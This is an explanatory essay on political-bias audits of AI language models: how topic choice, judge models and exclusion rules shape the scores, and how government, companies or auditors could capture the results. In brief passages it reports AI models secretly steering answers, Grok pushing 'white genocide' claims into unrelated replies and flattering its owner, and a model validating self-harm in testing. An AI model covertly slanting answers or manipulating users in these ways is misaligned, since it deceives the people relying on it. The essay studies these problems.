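# Protecting audits of political bias in AI models from partisan capture

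## What a viewpoint-bias audit is and how one is captured

A viewpoint-bias audit is a structured test of whether a language model favours one political side in its answers, its refusals or its emphasis. A language model is a computer program that produces text, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, then adjust it further, often with the help of people who rate its answers. Nobody writes the answers in advance, so any political slant comes from the training text, the ratings and the instructions the developer adds. Auditors usually look for slant by asking the model many political questions and studying its responses.

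Governments, AI companies and outside researchers all now audit AI models for political bias, and all have some stake in the result. A party in office may want proof that the models are biased against it. A company wants a product that customers of all political views will trust. Researchers have their own political views and funders. These audits therefore share an old problem with official inquiries, which is how to stop people who would benefit from a finding from controlling the result.

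### From topics to a published score

To audit a model for viewpoint bias, an auditor chooses topics, writes prompts (the requests given to the model), collects the answers, scores them against a standard and publishes the result.

An audit's result depends partly on which topics it covers and how it weights them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an audit with about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company drew from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural arguments over issues like gender roles and parenting. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covered 150 topics, mostly from current US politics, and gave every pair of prompts equal weight. Anthropic conceded that an ideal test might weight topics by how much the public cares about them. If a model slants left on immigration and right on taxes, doubling the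 weight of immigration makes the model score as more left-leaning, even though its answers are the same.

The next step is choosing the prompts. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, ranging from angry liberal to neutral to angry conservative. Anthropic used paired prompts, meaning two requests that differ only in political side, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. Its 1,350 pairs covered nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Academic audits have more often given the model a fixed questionnaire and placed its answers on an ideological scale. Wording matters a great deal in these audits. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that adding one phrase, which presented the asker as a conservative Republican, moved all six tested models across the partisan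 midline on a set of survey questions.

Even when collecting the answers, the auditor has to choose a version of the model, its settings and whether to include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic used system prompts only where the makers had published them, so it ran its own models with one and two competitors' models without. It warned that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. The same model also gives somewhat different answers on every run.

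Scoring is where most of the trouble sits. Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so auditors commonly use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first. The judge needs a standard, and the standards in use differ a lot:

- OpenAI's judge looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, and refusing without good reason.
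- Anthropic's judge compares the two answers in a pair for depth and quality, and separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges the opposing case.
- Chen, Burakowski and de Jong (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to predict votes on thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions and compared the predictions with how the parties had really voted.
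- *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, put an eight-part definition of neutrality into the judge's instructions, on the grounds that judgments against an unstated definition are hard to interpret or compare.

A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides identically, but OpenAI's fifth measure would still penalize it. Graders can also disagree when applying the same standard. When Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of answers, the new even-handedness scores differed most from the original ones for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to GPT-5 sometimes rating a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked.

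Others can find such things only if the audit's materials are published. Anthropic, which runs its evaluation before each model launch, released the dataset and the judge's instructions. *Clash of Languages* (2026), by other researchers, reused the rubric to study whether a model's neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. OpenAI's post gives a simplified version of its judge's instructions and an estimate based on real ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders can't repeat that estimate unless the company gives them access.

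### One rule, opposite findings

An audit's result can depend heavily on its scoring rule. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 political questions. Of the answers, 50 give both sides, 30 give only the left's view and 20 give only the right's. Define the lean as the number of left-only answers minus the number of right-only answers, divided by the number of answers that count. If all 100 count, the model leans 10 points left.

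Now the auditor adopts a rule excluding one-sided answers on matters of settled fact, and decides that it covers 15 of the left-only answers. This leaves 85 answers, 15 of them left-only and 20 right-only. The model now leans right by 5 answers in 85, or 5.9 points, though none of its answers has changed.

| Scoring rule (invented figures) | Left-only | Right-only | Answers counted | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
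| Count everything | 30 | 20 | 100 | 10 points left |
| Exclude 10 left-only answers as settled fact | 20 | 20 | 90 | none |
| Exclude 15 left-only answers as settled fact | 15 | 20 | 85 | 5.9 points right |
| Exclude 10 right-only answers as settled fact | 30 | 10 | 90 | 22.2 points left |

The tipping point is ten exclusions. Past that, whoever holds the list of settled facts holds the headline.

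An audit can hardly do without an exclusion rule, because it shouldn't mark a model down for failing to give the other side of whether smoking causes cancer. OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Both standards are sensible, but they require somebody to decide, topic by topic, where legitimate disagreement ends, and in politics that boundary is often what the parties are fighting about.

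### Capture and the things that look like it

Partisan capture occurs when a political side controls an audit's people, rules or methods so that its findings serve that side. "Capture" is a term from the study of regulation, where it usually means capture by industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define that as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their full definition.

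The 15 answers could have been excluded for any of four reasons, and the published figure would be 5.9 points right in each case. Officials of the governing party may have put people on the panel who could be relied on to exclude the answers, which is partisan capture. The company under audit may have pressed for the exclusion because it wanted a better score, which is industry capture. Two competent auditors may have disagreed about whether the science was settled, and the one who thought it was had the final word. Or a faulty script may have dropped the answers without anyone noticing.

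Evidence of capture therefore has to come from the audit's process, not the figure alone. It includes whether the auditor fixed the rule before seeing the scores and whether the same rule applied to right-only answers. An honest auditor who excludes a left-only answer on the causes of climate change should be equally ready to exclude a right-only answer on nuclear power causing fewer deaths than coal for the same energy. An auditor who has simply made a mistake corrects it on learning of it, whichever side the correction favors. The signs of capture are choices that repeatedly favor one result and trace back to someone with a stake in it. Industry capture and partisan capture can also overlap, since a company that hopes for government contracts has a commercial reason to want the finding that the governing party wants.

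Observers can also see capture where there is none. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers constantly misdiagnose it and accept plausible stories as proof. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one man with an interest in the matter predicted they would. Likewise, a partisan appointment to an audit panel is grounds for suspicion, but someone still has to show that the findings changed as a result, because otherwise each side can dismiss any result it dislikes as captured.

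### Where to push

A political side can gain some control over an audit through appointments, charters, conflict-of-interest rules, money and access to the model. The first three have a long history in government science advice. Money and access matter at least as much for AI.

*Appointments.* The appointing authority is the person or body that chooses the auditor or the members of a panel, and can usually remove them. If a panel of seven votes four to three to keep the 15 disputed answers in, the authority could reverse the finding by replacing one member of the majority with someone who would vote the other way.

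A charter is a written document that sets a body's task, membership, powers and procedures. It can determine an audit's result before the panel meets. For example, if the charter limits the audit to refusals, all 50 one-sided answers fall outside it because the model did answer those questions.

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or political tie that could sway a member's or auditor's judgement. Rules against such ties protect an audit, but they also limit who can take part. A ban on anyone who has taken money from an AI company excludes many of the people who know how the models work. A ban on political donors applies to everyone, but if one profession gives mostly to one party, the ban mostly excludes that party's supporters.

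An auditor who depends on a funder for next year's grant or contract has a reason to avoid findings the funder would dislike. Universities can face this pressure too. An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation, warns that they increasingly depend on governments and corporations for support and may be less independent in judging agencies as a result.

Controlling access to the model is one way to capture an audit. Anybody can type questions into a public chatbot, but only the company can supply real user conversations, unreleased versions or confirmation that the model under test is the one customers get. It can grant these to a friendly auditor and withhold them from a hostile one. A government with power over the company can pressure it to do the same.

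### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

A US law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, targets several of these levers. It governs outside panels that advise the federal executive branch on subjects from vaccines to air pollution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010), Congress acted because many members and citizens thought such panels were duplicative, inefficient and poorly overseen, and because some thought they met in private and served the public badly. Environmental panels were a particular concern. *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, an assessment from the Environmental Law Reporter, recounts that industrial interests had historically dominated them. FACA was the first law to require that panels have balanced membership.

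The act's text, in the U.S. Code (2024), has four requirements that bear on capture.

1. **A filed charter.** A committee may not meet or take any action until officials have filed one. It must state the committee's objectives and scope, its duties, the official it reports to, its estimated costs and how often it expects to meet.
2. **Fair balance.** Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and also in terms of the work the committee has to do. So a panel needs a spread of opinion and the right skills.
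3. **Open meetings and records.** The public may attend, and may file statements. The agency must give notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the committee must keep detailed minutes. Papers prepared for or by the committee are open to inspection, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. An agency head can close a meeting on certain legal grounds, but has to give the reasons in writing.
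4. **Protection from inappropriate influence.** There must be provisions to assure that the advice reflects the committee's independent judgment, free of improper influence from the appointing authority or any special interest.

The fourth requirement covers inappropriate influence by the appointing authority as well as by special interests. It is weaker than it looks, because the clauses on balance and influence are instructions to congressional committees on how to write legislation, and they bind the President and agency heads only "to the extent they are applicable". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have noted that the act never defines that extent. The regulations under the act, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require agency heads to develop procedures against inappropriate influence. But under the same regulations, members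 serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a statute, a presidential directive or the committee's founding authority says otherwise. An official who has a duty not to influence a panel improperly can therefore still be free to dismiss all its members.

FACA panels only advise, too. Federal officials make the decisions, and a designated federal employee must attend each meeting and may adjourn it.

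Much bias auditing would fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The act does not cover a company that tests its own models, a panel that advises a state government, or a committee that a university or charity creates and runs without federal management or control. It also does not cover a committee made up wholly of federal employees, or one whose job is mainly to carry out government decisions. If a federal agency had its own staff run the test, FACA would not require a charter, a balanced panel or an open meeting. Anyone who wants those protections for an audit will often have to write them into a statute or contract.

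### How far science advice is a guide

Science advisory panels are a useful comparison mainly because they have a longer record. Bias audits of language models are a few years old, and hardly any have continued through a change of government. Science advisory bodies have worked under presidents of both parties for half a century. Their charters and membership lists are published, and people have sued when they thought the rules had been broken. The two are also similar in structure. In both, a small group chosen by someone with an interest in the outcome applies technical methods to a question with political consequences.

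The comparison has one important weakness. Science panels answer questions that have expert communities. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a preliminary ruling, federal judge Murphy (2026) could find the remade federal vaccine committee probably out of balance because there was a "relevant expert community" to compare its members with. For political neutrality, there are experts on parties and public opinion, but no profession whose members agree on what a neutral answer about abortion looks like. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that very different measures might give quite different results. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) goes further, arguing that true neutrality is unattainable in theory and in practice, though developers can usefully approximate it.

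This changes what "fair balance" can mean. A vaccine panel can be balanced by including a range of views among people who know about vaccines, but a bias audit probably needs some balance between political sides, which encourages each side to send loyalists. It also removes a check on capture. If a captured vaccine panel gives bad advice, disease figures may eventually expose it, but no later event will reveal that a model really leaned 10 points left all along.

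The gap is narrower for some parts of the work. Experts can assess whether a sample is large enough, whether a judge model grades consistently, and whether a result holds after rewording, and the history of science advice applies to these questions fairly directly. It applies much less to choosing what counts as balanced or settled.

People disagree about whether government, the companies themselves, or outside auditors who belong to neither should do the auditing. Supporters of these options disagree about whether a neutral measure of bias exists, whether whoever appoints an audit body's members determines its findings, whether a written charter restrains anyone, whether conflict-of-interest rules protect independence, and whether good procedure earns trust across political parties.

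## The case for government audits

Since July 2025 the US government has required the language models it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed to treat hidden political steering of a model as deceiving its users. Supporters of government audits can defend both measures, and can also argue that companies shouldn't audit themselves when a government can make them open their records.

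### The government as a customer

The least contested argument is that a buyer may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a slanted model spends public money on it and passes the slant on to citizens who had no say in which chatbot they got. President Trump made this argument in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on July 23, 2025. He objected in the order to one major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them, and to another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would do so for people of other races. He accepted that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace, but held that it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

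The order sets two procurement standards, the Unbiased AI Principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

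Neutrality in this sense is hard to audit because much of it depends on what the developer intended. Paired prompts can show that a model writes better essays for one party than for the other, but not that anyone intended it. The principle also allows a slant that the vendor admits to, and Trump directed officials to let vendors meet that condition by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

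Even some strong critics accept that a buyer may set such terms. In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) wrote that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, since a government can generally decide what speech to adopt.

Conditions on a purchase can still affect people who aren't party to it. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, makes this point about state laws. Companies generally can't build fifty versions of the same model, so a large state's rules can become national ones. Federal purchasing conditions could have the same effect, since the federal government is a larger customer than any state. Defenders of those conditions can answer that a vendor doesn't need to retrain its model,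 because it can give the government's copy a different system prompt. That answer is fair for tone and balance, but weaker for anything that comes from training.

If a government may, as a buyer, reject a model because it dislikes the model's answers, then a rejection shows only that this government disliked them, not that the model is biased. Politicians and rival vendors will still be tempted to cite it as evidence of bias.

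### From the order to a contract

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, turned the order into instructions in M-26-04, a memo its director issued on December 11. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model. It keeps the order's wording almost intact but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, and the memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

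M-26-04 works through paperwork. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model (a "model card", or its equivalent for the system or the data), user guides, and some channel for complaints, which can be an ordinary inbox. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for:

- the system prompt, and the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block
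- training steps that affect how factual the answers are, and any training done outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include a US state
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when they could. He also told them to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If the agency terminates after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the executive order makes the vendor pay for taking the model out of service.

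M-26-04 doesn't contain a test. It has no topic list, scoring rule or pass mark, and each agency decides for itself whether a model complies. The invented model described earlier leaned 10 points left under one scoring rule and 5.9 points right under another. One agency could accept that model and another could reject it while both followed the memo.

The Energy Department has gone further than OMB. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, includes a ready-made contract clause that covers a model's behavior as well as its maker's intentions. By default, the system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for this, using paired prompts where feasible, check again every year, and give the department a summary on request.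 The clause doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

It is also unclear about who writes the questions, which matters most for capture. The contractor must run its evaluations on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A vendor could read that as permission to bring its own test, and an official could read it as authority to dictate one.

A third set of terms comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. The law firm Crowell & Moring analyzed a June draft in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and found that it protected vendors more than GSA's earlier version did. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued a clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo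 to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the language was to take effect on October 19 and included changes that some industry groups had requested.

| Terms | Who decides that a model fails | By what test | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Each agency | None specified; the agency works from the vendor's documents | Take corrective action |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | The government, if it "reasonably determines" a material failure | The contractor's own tests, with no pass mark | Carry out an acceptable plan of correction within a set period |
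| GSA draft, June 2026 | The contracting officer | Compliance with the two principles | Receive written notice and the basis for the finding, then fix the problem |

The Energy clause does not specify an appeal process. A vendor that disagreed would have to use the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, which lets contractors challenge a contracting officer's final decision before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The board or court would consider whether the government's determination was reasonable, not whether the model is biased. Members of the public have no enforceable rights under the executive order, since Trump disclaimed any intention to create rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

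### Hidden steering as deception

The FTC's theory covers models that no agency buys. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The commission considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to the consumer's decisions. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on July 7, 2026, describes how this applies to chatbots.

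*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lays out the FTC's reasoning. Companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask, faithfully and accurately, so users reasonably expect this. A company that secretly trains its model to serve some other aim has misled them, even if it never told an outright lie. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

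The FTC would object to an ordinary mistake, such as a model inventing a court case because the technology is imperfect, only if the company had misstated how often such mistakes happen. A company can also avoid liability through disclosure, but the disclosure has to be prominent and lasting enough to change what users expect, so a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

Under this theory, the FTC wouldn't always have to decide which answers are true, which is attractive to anyone wary of giving the government that role. It could investigate whether the company hid its aims, and company records can help settle that. Hidden steering also seems to happen. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and after a later update it heaped unrealistic praise on Musk. Both examples come from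 the three digital-rights groups, which oppose the FTC's proposal.

Other commenters backed parts of the theory. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people come to rely on them for legal, financial and medical help. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

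The FTC's argument is weakest on what users expect, a step it supported by quoting advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the commission cited Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", along with a figure that over 90 percent of users don't fact-check AI answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that the FTC offered no survey, no study of consumer understanding and no complaint data, and that the two companies promised different things. They have a point. The 90 percent figure, which the FTC took from a magazine column, suggests that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they think the developer was trying to achieve.

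Congress gave the FTC five seats and barred any party from holding more than three. Only two commissioners voted on the proposed statement, both in favor, according to the FTC (2026). Comments closed on July 31, and as of early December 2026 the statement still appears to be a proposal. Even a final version would only tell companies how the FTC intends to use a law that already binds them, and would create no new legal duties.

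### The quarrel over Colorado

The FTC wrote the statement because Trump directed it, in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. He singled out Colorado.

Colorado's original AI law required companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning that they affect one group more harshly even if nobody intended it. PPC Land reports that xAI sued over the law in April 2026, that the Justice Department joined the suit, and that a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. The legislature then replaced it with a revised act that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC contends that this version "poses many of the same concerns". It argues that a developer that could be liable for its customers' discriminatory decisions may quietly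 adjust its model's answers, and that doing so while still advertising accuracy deceives users. The agency adds that obeying state law would be no defense, and that federal law would override the state law wherever the two conflict.

The three groups say this misdescribes the act, which applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The act requires developers to supply documentation and businesses using the tools to notify the people affected, and it divides liability under existing discrimination law. The groups argue that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocate for low-income consumers, disputes the premise that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination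 Laws*. A correction can make the system more or less accurate, depending on whether the original output was right. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might respond that a state law can be an obstacle to federal law without contradicting it, if it pushes developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully.

Opposition to the FTC as an auditor of political slant comes from conservative and libertarian commenters as well as the administration's usual opponents. The R Street Institute shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, and counts more than 1,800 AI-related measures pending nationwide, most of them in the states. But it wants the agency to deal with those laws "without engaging in algorithmic speech policing." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also welcomed the attention to state laws and urged restraint on Section 5.

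State attorneys general can play the same role as the FTC. Colorado's attorney general has sole authority to enforce the revised act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Crowell & Moring reports that the unit will also provide technical expertise for investigations across the office. States have their own laws against deceptive trade practices, and voters elect most attorneys general. An ambitious attorney general from either party could apply the FTC's reasoning to whichever company their voters dislike.

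### The First Amendment

The main legal objection to the FTC's plan is that a model's answers are protected speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that people make choices at every step of training, so there is no purely factual version of the model underneath. On this view, an order to stop distorting the output is in practice an order to make different choices.

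The groups also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws on social media. The Court reasoned that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression". The groups argue that any protection this gives a news feed also covers a chatbot. They compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised the truth and must either change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They also object that the FTC's examples of distortion, "historical injustices" and "equity", come from one side of politics. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

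Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not editorial judgment. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the remedy. In its earlier AI cases, the FTC pursued specific claims, such as that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and a company could comply by dropping the claim. The groups say that under the new theory, a company would have to either rebuild its product to suit the FTC's reading of its advertising or announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. They doubt that the government can compel such an announcement, because courts have generally allowed it to require sellers to disclose only "purely factual and uncontroversial information."

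The groups may be relying too heavily on *Moody*. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for further review, and Justice Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment analysis might change if a platform lets an AI tool make its decisions. The Court did not decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers.

The two camps are closer on disclosure than they sound. The groups would accept some rules requiring companies to disclose facts, such as model cards or the text of system prompts, both of which already appear in M-26-04. They think bias benchmarks are too unreliable to mandate yet. If a government collected and published the disclosed facts and let others judge the model, it would avoid most of the groups' objections, but it would also give up the power to declare that a model has failed.

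### Companies grading themselves

A company that audits its own model loses sales if the result is bad, and it can withhold the material outsiders would need to check its work. A government, unlike a university, can order the company to hand over that material. In 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, data handling and revenue, according to PPC Land.

American officials have so far made little use of this advantage in testing for bias. The OMB memo lets agencies request the vendor's own evaluations, and the Energy Department has contractors run the tests and summarize them. In both cases companies still test their own models, and officials review the results. This can be defended by comparison with company accounts, which firms prepare themselves and are held responsible for. Since compliance is a condition of payment, a vendor that faked its results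 could be sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. That threat should deter outright lying, but it is much harder to prosecute a vendor for choosing test topics that make its model look good.

A government that did the testing would have to decide what is true, and it has an interest in the answer. The three groups give vaccines as an example. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses, and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". An auditor who took the agency's page as the standard could fail a model for giving the answer the evidence supports. A defender of the order can answer that its truth-seeking requirement explicitly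 puts scientific inquiry first, so the vendor could defend itself with the studies, but the vendor would have to present them to an official whose department answers to the same president.

### When the state sets the viewpoint and the test

In China, the state decides what a model should say and checks whether it does. Interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must go through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The process includes asking the model politically sensitive questions to see which it answers and how.

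Unlike the American rules, this procedure has clear authority, tests models before release, and prevents a company that fails from launching. But the test measures loyalty to one viewpoint, and running it more carefully would only measure that loyalty more exactly. By contrast, an American vendor that loses a federal contract can still sell the same model to everyone else, and one that the FTC accuses can defend itself in court. The FTC's proposal would narrow this difference somewhat by extending federal judgments about ideology to models that private customers use.

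### Pressures on a government auditor

The FTC's proposal shows how directly an appointing official can shape an audit. The president ordered the statement and chose its subject. When FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced it, he said public comments would help the commission produce a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of expanding American dominance in AI. An auditor who wanted to look independent would avoid this kind of direction and language, though neither would prove that a particular finding was captured.

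The government's choice of targets is better evidence of partisanship than its officials' statements. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation contend that the FTC took no action against xAI over Grok, although Grok's behavior fits the theory of hidden steering as well as any known case. The Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler". In February 2026, by contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the government later temporarily restricted its newest models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation isn't neutral, since it filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over its treatment. The government's dispute with Anthropic also had other causes, including the company's terms for military use. Still, if the FTC's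 policy is ever adopted, a fair test would be whether the commission brings a case against a company the president likes.

Elections put pressure on an auditor even when nobody gives an order. OMB's memos of April 2025 rescinded and replaced the previous administration's rules on buying AI, and its memo M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. A new president could keep the whole system and change only the list of dogmas. Vendors know this, and a prudent one will try not to offend either the current government or the next.

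Congress and the courts can rein in an agency that goes too far. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the Washington Post mocked the agency as a "great national nanny" and that Congress cut back its powers. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw the order out in 2010, because a policy statement can't give an agency authority that Congress withheld. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have proposed a law that would allow suits against federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech.

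Vendors also push back, and they succeeded in changing GSA's clause. The March 2026 draft made a vendor pay to remove a model that broke the Unbiased AI Principles, with no time to fix the problem, no limit on the cost, and no obligation for the government to explain its finding. After strong objections from industry, the June draft added all three protections, and Crowell & Moring note that GSA also dropped a reference to DEI as an example of dogma. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were still complaining in August, some about the principles themselves (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). This was lobbying by the companies under audit, which is how industry capture usually starts. But an official who has to give a vendor written notice and the basis for a finding will find it harder to fail a model for partisan reasons.

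## The case for companies auditing themselves

The vendors that objected to GSA's clause are also the organizations best equipped to test a language model. They have user conversations and unreleased versions that outsiders lack, and they can change what they dislike before any customer sees it. Defenders of self-auditing base their case on this advantage. Critics object that the same access lets a company decide what everyone else sees.

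### What only the company knows

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations in Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent. The political share reached about 10 percent on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures.

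Auditors should care how a model answers questions about judicial races. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for county judge has little besides the model's answer to go on, so a slant there could change more votes than a slant on abortion, where most people have long since made up their minds. Anthropic's published bias test covers subjects such as abortion, police reform and education policy, and a good score on it gives little assurance about judicial races. An outsider would have had to guess that this gap mattered.

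The company can also fix what it finds, whereas a government can reject a slanted model and an academic can write about it, but neither can change it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, describes how testers noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic partly fixed the problem before launch by adding wording to the system prompt. It could treat a political slant the same way.

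### Two tests and who set them

OpenAI published its bias test in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November. Each company made nearly every choice that could affect its result.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics | OpenAI, from party platforms and cultural issues | Anthropic, from 60 broad categories of US politics |
| Whose standard | OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for how its models should behave | Anthropic's own definition of even-handedness |
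| Judge model | OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four of its own | Two of its own and four from rivals |
| What outsiders can reuse | Ten sample questions and simplified judge's instructions | All the prompts and the judge's instructions |

In both cases the judge was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own answers.

OpenAI's judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said bias was about 30 percent lower in its GPT-5 models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. A score of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and is useful mainly for comparing two models under the same judge.

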